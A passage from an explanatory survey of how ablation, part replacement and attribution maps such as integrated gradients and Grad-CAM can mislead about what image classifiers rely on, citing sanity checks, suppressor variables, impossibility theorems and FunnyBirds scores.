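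In language models, later components can also partly make up for a removed one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes some of this to components that had been counteracting the removed one and stop when it is gone. Whether or not this happens in image classifiers, a small drop in the class score is weak evidence that a unit is unimportant.

### Removing latents from modern classifiers

Sharma compared both kinds of removal for eight latents of the aircraft classifier, using the 50 image patches that activated each latent most. To remove the visible part, Sharma blurred a block of 3 by 3 positions around the patch. To remove the latent, Sharma set it to zero at all 49 positions and measured the change relative to an autoencoder with every latent intact. The table gives averages over the eight latents:

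| Removal | Drop in the raw class score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Region around the patch blurred | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Random region blurred | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Latent set to zero | 0.10 | 0% |
| Random latent set to zero | 0.00 | 0% |

The regions clearly matter, but no single latent has much effect. Sharma's explanation, that the evidence for a class is spread over several latents and positions, is plausible. However, the two removals are very unequal. The blurred block covers nearly a fifth of the image, so around the landing gear of a Boeing 737 it also removes parts of the engines and fuselage. Some of the random regions probably contain mostly sky, which makes them a weak control. Zeroing a group of related latents, as Sharma proposes for future work, would better test whether the evidence is spread out.

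Removing latents can visibly change a classifier's decisions. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) removed latents to improve accuracy on the group of images that a CLIP-based classifier classified least accurately. The best of more than 50 combinations of layer and autoencoder raised accuracy on this group from 77.78 to 86.67 per cent, while some combinations lowered it. All the accuracies for the group are multiples of 1/180, so it probably contains 180 images, in which case the best combination increased the number classified correctly by 16.

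The layer matters too, because information about a part spreads to other positions. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested this with pairs of images that differ in one cue, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer, they took the features at the cue's position from the image without the cue and inserted them into the network's processing of the image with it. If $z$ is the original class score, $z_{\text{without}}$ the score without the cue and $z_l$ the score after the swap at layer $l$, the share of the cue's effect that the swap undoes is

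$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z_{\text{without}}}.$$

In early layers, the swap undid most of the effect. In 86 to 93 per cent of the pairs, it stopped working at some layer, typically 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network, and did not work in any later layer. By then, the cue's influence had reached other positions. Wang and Lu tested backgrounds and accompanying objects, but the leakage between parts suggests wheels would behave similarly. Zeroing a late wheel unit only at the wheels could therefore have little effect even if the decision depends on the wheels.

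### Replacing a part or pasting one in

Removing a part takes away support for the original class but adds none for any other class. Suppose a bird's species has a score of 10 and the runner-up has 7, and the belly contributes 2 of the 10 points. Removing the belly lowers the first score to 8, so the prediction stays the same. Replacing it with the runner-up species' belly also adds 2 points to the runner-up's score, which raises it to 9 and changes the prediction.

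Tomczyk and colleagues found that replacing a part changed the prediction more often than removing it in IsoPartFormer, their model that processes each part separately. On 60 bird photographs, removing one part changed the prediction in 2 per cent of cases, while replacing it with the same part of a bird from the runner-up species moved the prediction to that species in 14 per cent. For the breast and belly, the figure was 60 per cent. When they replaced parts in order of their contribution, the prediction moved to the runner-up for 97 per cent of the photographs, after an average of 1.4 parts. Removal alone would have suggested that the model's predictions barely depend on individual parts.

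Removing a feature from an image tests whether it is necessary for the classifier's decision, while adding it to another image tests whether it is sufficient to change the decision there. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) treats necessity and sufficiency as separate properties of a set of pixels. It also describes pixels that are in neither kind of explanation but still change the classifier's confidence.

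In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used pasting to test what a ResNet-50 associates with a class. They generated patches that made the network classify bees as flies, and these patches contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network treats a bee together with coloured balls as a fly, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light next to a bee. The prediction changed from bee, with 55 per cent confidence, to fly, with 97 per cent.

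A feature can therefore raise a class score without being part of the object, as traffic lights are not part of flies. Conversely, small pasted photographs of a target class gave that class an average confidence of only 0.24 per cent. The effect also depends on the rest of the image, as the patches that made the classifier label traffic lights as flies looked different from those that worked on bees. Casper and colleagues chose the pasted objects by hand, displayed the most successful images and called their evaluation a proof of concept, so the examples do not show how common such associations are.

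The same test could show whether a wheel raises the car score outside its usual setting, for example when pasted onto a photograph of a cow. But the pasted wheel also hides part of the cow and adds a sharp edge, so one would have to compare its effect on the score with that of a dinner plate of the same size pasted in the same place.

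## How attribution maps mislead about the features behind a decision

An attribution map is a heat map that assigns each image location a share of the class score. A computer can usually calculate one in moments, without the mask and plausible filler needed to remove a part from a photograph. If the map for "car" highlights the wheels, most people will conclude that the network chose "car" because of the wheels. Whether the map supports that conclusion depends first on what its formula measures.

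### What three common maps measure

Let $S_c(x)$ be the score of class $c$ on image $x$. The simplest map is the input gradient, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define for each pixel $i$ as

$$E_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

A pixel's gradient measures how quickly the class score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. Larger changes can have quite different effects. Suppose the car score rises by 10 points as a wheel fades in from invisible to half visible, and then stays level. When the wheel is fully visible, the gradient is zero, even though removing the wheel would lower the score by 10 points.

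Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually a black one, to the photograph:

$$E_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The values add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. In the fading example, the gradient with respect to visibility is 20 in the first half of the path and zero in the second, so the wheel correctly gets the average, 10. But the values always depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a perfectly black tyre gets no attribution even if the car score depends on it heavily.

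Grad-CAM works on the activation maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If $f_k(u,v)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $(u,v)$ on a grid of $N$ positions, the map is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(u,v)}, \qquad G_c(u,v) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(u,v)\Big).$$

In a network that simply adds up its last activation maps, $\alpha_k^c$ is the unit's weight for the class. Before the formula replaces negative values with zero, the sum over units at each position equals that position's exact contribution to the class score.

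That sum also doesn't show how much each unit contributed. If a wheel-shape unit contributes 2 points at the wheel and a rubber unit contributes 8, the map shows 10, as it would if the two contributions were swapped. Because of leakage between parts, the activations at the wheel's position can also contain information from elsewhere on the car.

### A highlighted place can stand for several features

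*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether maps teach people how a classifier decides, using 1,150 participants. Participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, an attribution map for each. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps. Each person did this three times, with one type of map throughout. A control group got heat maps that marked generally eye-catching regions and had nothing to do with the classifier.

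There were three tasks. In one, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, a classifier distinguished two families of leaves that people cannot tell apart by outline. The last used an ImageNet classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who saw no maps. Occlusion maps record how much the score falls when a patch covers each region, and SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of the image:

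| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

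Colin and colleagues think this is because maps show where to look but not what to look for. People can easily name snow once a map highlights it, but they can't tell from a highlight over a fox's ears whether the classifier uses their size, outline or colour. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look, and found that maps were less useful the more alike the regions were. But this correlation rests on only three tasks, which differ in many other ways. People who saw no maps were right only about 60 per cent of the time on the foxes, so the rule may have been too hard to learn from 15 examples.

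More worrying for the field, standard faithfulness scores did not predict which maps would help people. These scores measure how much deleting the highest-ranked pixels lowers the class score. If anything, maps with better scores were slightly less useful.

Concept-based methods try to supply the missing "what". CRAFT and concept relevance propagation, for example, draw a separate map for each feature instead of one map for the whole class. A recent method of this kind is Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), *ConEx*, which works as follows:

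1. A language model lists visual attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak" for hornbills, and a segmentation model outlines them in photographs.
2. For each attribute, ConEx takes the average activations for the outlined regions and subtracts the average for regions that show other attributes. The result is a direction in activation space.
3. A sum of the activation maps, weighted by that direction, shows where the attribute seems to be present.
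4. ConEx multiplies this by a map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, back towards the input. Only places where the attribute is present and relevant remain.

In one study, 58 people saw a highlighted region and had to pick the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72 per cent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58 and 34 per cent for two older concept methods.

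People can recognise ConEx's concepts, but that does not show the names are right. The direction for "yellow beak" only has to separate yellow beaks from regions such as wings and feet, and a direction that responds to anything yellow could do that fairly well. Elisha and colleagues check their directions on new regions with the same attributes. This would not reveal whether the direction responds only to colour, but testing it on grey beaks and yellow feet would.

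### Maps that barely change when the weights are random

If an attribution map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by progressively randomizing a trained network's weights, from the last layer back to the first, and recomputing the maps after each step.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but discards negative values each time it passes backwards through a ReLU. Its maps are crisp and look convincing. The maps from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, also stayed the same with random weights. The crisp maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using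 a classifier.

After several blocks of layers were given random weights, a viewer could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map. But the original pattern of positive and negative values was gone, and the rank correlation with the original map was near zero unless the signs were ignored. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies the gradients by $x_i - \bar{x}_i$, which is the photograph itself when the baseline is black. Even meaningless gradients therefore produce a map that looks like a bird.

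In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network is no better than guessing on new images, so it cannot have learned what a handwritten 0 looks like. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit.

Later work extended the test to other methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps also kept the structure of a bird after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and that a modified version of LRP removed most of this structure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the eight methods it compared, all those that leave the gradient calculation unmodified were sensitive to the weights.

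The main objection is that when a picture contains one object on a plain background, a sensible map has little else to highlight, and it may resemble a random network's map for that reason alone. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with more than one object, where the label depends on only one of them. If an image shows a digit beside a shape, for example, a network trained to name the digit should produce a different map from one trained to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, highlighting the object that determined the label.

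The objection shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, so the original test does not prove the method worthless. But on photographs, the maps still looked equally good with and without training, so someone who sees a crisp outline of a wheel in such a map cannot tell whether the classifier used the wheel or the photograph merely had strong edges there. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

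### Regions that say nothing about the class

A map can be right about the network and still mislead the reader. Let $s$ be +1 for photographs of cars and −1 for all others, and let $d$ be the brightness of the scene, which is unrelated to the class. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, one measured at the wheels and one at the road:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

On its own, $x_2$ is useless, since a bright road is as likely without a car as with one. But it lets the classifier subtract the lighting from $x_1$. The best linear rule is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$ and is therefore always right. A rule that used only $x_1$ would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time if $d$ followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

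The gradient of this rule is 1 for the wheels and −1 for the road. On a bright photograph of a car, with $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 4 to the wheels and −3 to the road. A heat map that shows only magnitudes would make the road look nearly as important as the wheels, and a reader would probably conclude that the classifier treats roads as evidence of cars.

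*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses this kind of two-input problem and warns that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from inputs correlated with the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a proof by Kindermans and colleagues that, when the model is linear, the scores from gradient-based methods and LRP reduce to the model's weights. These methods therefore cannot avoid giving the suppressor $x_2$ a nonzero score, because its weight is not zero.

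*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of "important". An input can influence the model's decision, or it can have a statistical relation to the class. The map is correct in the first sense. The classifier does use the road, and setting $x_2$ to zero would change the score from 1 to 4, so a removal test would highlight the road too. The mistake is to read this influence as evidence for the class and conclude that the classifier recognises cars by the road.

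### Cues that nobody is looking for

A main use of attribution maps is to catch a classifier that relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such classifiers by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the cue's class more than 85 per cent of the time. For a normal classifier, the figure had to be under 10 per cent.

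They then compared maps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. On hand X-rays that contained the tag, maps from the tag-dependent network scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. So the maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. But maps from the normal network, which did not use the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. Guided backpropagation was the best of the four methods at highlighting the tag when it mattered, but it was also the worst for false alarms. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

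The problem is harder to detect when an engineer does not know about the tag and examines only images without it. The maps cannot highlight the missing tag, so the engineer could only notice that they look odd in some other way. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of the tag-dependent and normal networks on such images and concluded that they do not reliably reveal the network's dependence on the tag. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. But the engineer has no normal network to compare with, and two normal networks might differ as much.

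They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers. TCAV scores how much a class depends on concepts that the user chooses, and influence functions list the training images that affected a prediction most:

| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warned of possible cues |
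|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty classifier. The maps helped a little, since people without a warning rated the faulty classifier a point lower than the normal one. However, a rating of 3 is neutral and would not stop anyone from using the classifier.

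*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues against the general conclusion. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations differ between networks with and without an unknown cue. The method applies to all types of explanation, and the paper finds that some may be effective. Such a score can show that the explanations contain information about the cue, but not whether a person would notice it. Colin and colleagues' participants did learn to predict the husky classifier, but its cue was large, easy to name and visible in the images they studied.

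### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Perhaps a better formula would solve these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of formulas cannot reliably answer a basic question, which is how the score responds when a feature changes moderately. For example, would the car score fall if the tyre were slightly lighter? The theorem needs three assumptions:

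- The method is complete, so its values add up to the difference between the score on the image and the average score on the baseline. It is also linear, so if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question.
- The possible models are flexible enough to behave in either of the ways one wants to tell apart near the image, and to follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are.

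Integrated gradients satisfies the first assumption. So does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to many combinations of other features. For any rule that turns such a method's output into a yes or no, let sensitivity be its lowest success rate over all the models for which the answer is yes, and specificity its lowest success rate over those for which the answer is no. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

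which is no better than flipping a coin.

To see why, suppose the only feature is the brightness of a tyre, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the photograph. Three models all score 0 at the baseline and 10 at the photograph, but near the photograph one score is rising with brightness, one is flat and one is falling. Completeness forces the feature's attribution to be 10 in all three cases, so the attribution cannot show whether making the tyre brighter would raise or lower the score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one can add such a curve in one feature without changing how the score depends on the others. The result also covers groups of features, so treating a whole part as one feature does not avoid the problem.

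The theorem concerns worst cases, so attribution methods may do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. On three sets of small images, all the methods did little better than guessing, including the input gradient, which the theorem does not cover. But these tests changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10 per cent of its range, so they are weak evidence about object parts, whose pixels change together.

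The theorem does not rule out every approach. All the usual methods are correct for linear models, and Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the input gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. To answer a precise question, researchers can skip the map and run the classifier repeatedly on altered images. If there is a limit on how steeply the score can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect dependence on a ten-pixel watermark over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

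Far fewer runs can be enough for a narrower question. *DECAF* (You, 2026) starts with a pair of images that differ in one factor, such as the same car with and without wheels. It reveals both images gradually and records the difference in score at each stage. If the final difference is substantial, intermediate differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, all of them count as fragility. For example, if the differences at three stages are 3, −1 and 4, the averages over the three stages are 7/3 for evidence and 1/3 for contradiction.

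You tested this on classifiers that could recognise an object by its shape or by the colour of the wall behind it. Across 52 snapshots from training, the difference between the evidence for the wall and the evidence for the shape correlated at 0.94 with how much accuracy the classifier lost when the usual wall colours were reversed. This is strong support, because the loss of accuracy is an independent measure of what the classifier relied on. But the method still requires a good image of the car without wheels, and the results depend partly on how you reveal the pictures. In a test on photographs with altered backgrounds, changing only the reveal order more than quadrupled the fragility, while the evidence barely changed.

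*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete across the networks that someone might have trained. Suppose wheels and windows nearly always appear together, and two networks are equally accurate, but one relies more on wheels and the other more on windows. A ranking that is faithful to both networks has to change between them, so it is not stable. A ranking that does not order the two features is not complete. A ranking can still be correct for one particular network, but "wheels matter more than windows for recognising cars" may be true only of that network.

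### Birds with removable parts

Measuring how accurate attribution maps are in practice requires knowing which features the classifier used, and part masks don't show this. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that people can annotate where an object is, but not what evidence a network relied on. A map can highlight the wheel when the network used the road, or correctly highlight the road and get a low score because it misses the car.

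FunnyBirds, with its removable parts, comes much closer. Hesse and colleagues add up a map's values inside each of the five parts and compare the totals with what happens when the parts disappear. They calculate three scores:

- Completeness combines several checks of whether the highlighted parts are enough to identify the bird, whether the prediction changes without them, and whether the map avoids parts that do not matter.
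- Correctness is based on the rank correlation $\rho$ between each part's total in the map and the drop in the class score when that part is missing. The published score is $(1+\rho)/2$, so 0.5 means no relation at all.
- Contrastivity tests whether the map moves to the right parts when one asks about another species. Guessing gives 0.5.

The table shows $\rho$ itself instead of the correctness score. RISE hides many random regions of the image and averages the results, and ERIG is a new variant of integrated gradients from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. The last three rows are networks with built-in explanations, including *SIC* (2025), which classifies images by their similarity to stored examples:

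| Network | Explanation | Completeness | Rank correlation | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | ConEx | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50 | ERIG | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Vision transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
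| Vision transformer | ERIG | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| BagNet | Built in | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| SIC | Built in | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| ProtoPNet | Prototypes | 0.75 | −0.52 | 0.46 |

The high contrastivity of integrated gradients is the best evidence against the claim that such maps are no better than guessing. On whole parts of these birds, the maps clearly contain information about the network. The rank correlations are much weaker, with even the best below 0.6, so a map may well include the right parts but put them in the wrong order of importance. Some of this mismatch may come from how importance was measured, because removing one part at a time gives misleading results when parts are redundant.

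Besides being uninformative about the order, ProtoPNet's explanations often match a prototype to a patch that doesn't show the same part. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 matched patches. Only 51 per cent touched the same part as the prototype they supposedly resembled, and 26 per cent touched no part of the bird.

Recent methods have improved the scores modestly. ERIG beats the other methods in its own comparison by an average of 3.4 per cent on completeness and 2.1 per cent on contrastivity. Hesse and colleagues found that retraining a vision transformer could change the individual scores of integrated gradients by 0.02 to 0.11, so gains of this size may not carry over to another network. In You's comparison on FunnyBirds and ImageNet, DECAF, which needs no gradients, outperforms the general-purpose attribution methods.

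ERIG also gives some credit to pixels that the model ignores. At each step from the baseline to the photograph, it divides the change in score among the pixels in proportion to $\exp(g_i^2/\tau)$, where $g_i$ is pixel $i$'s gradient and $\tau$ is usually 3. This quantity is never zero, so every pixel gets a share. If a model has two inputs and its score equals the first, ERIG still assigns 42 per cent of the score to the second. The same rule makes the maps about 47 times as stable, on average, as those of the next-best method when the image changes slightly. But a map that gave every pixel the same value would be perfectly stable, so stability alone is weak evidence that a map is right.

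FunnyBirds also cannot test whether a map identifies the right property of a part. Its beaks differ in shape, colour or both, and removing a beak removes both properties. A map with perfect scores would show that the classifier relied on the beak, but the classifier might have used only the beak's colour.
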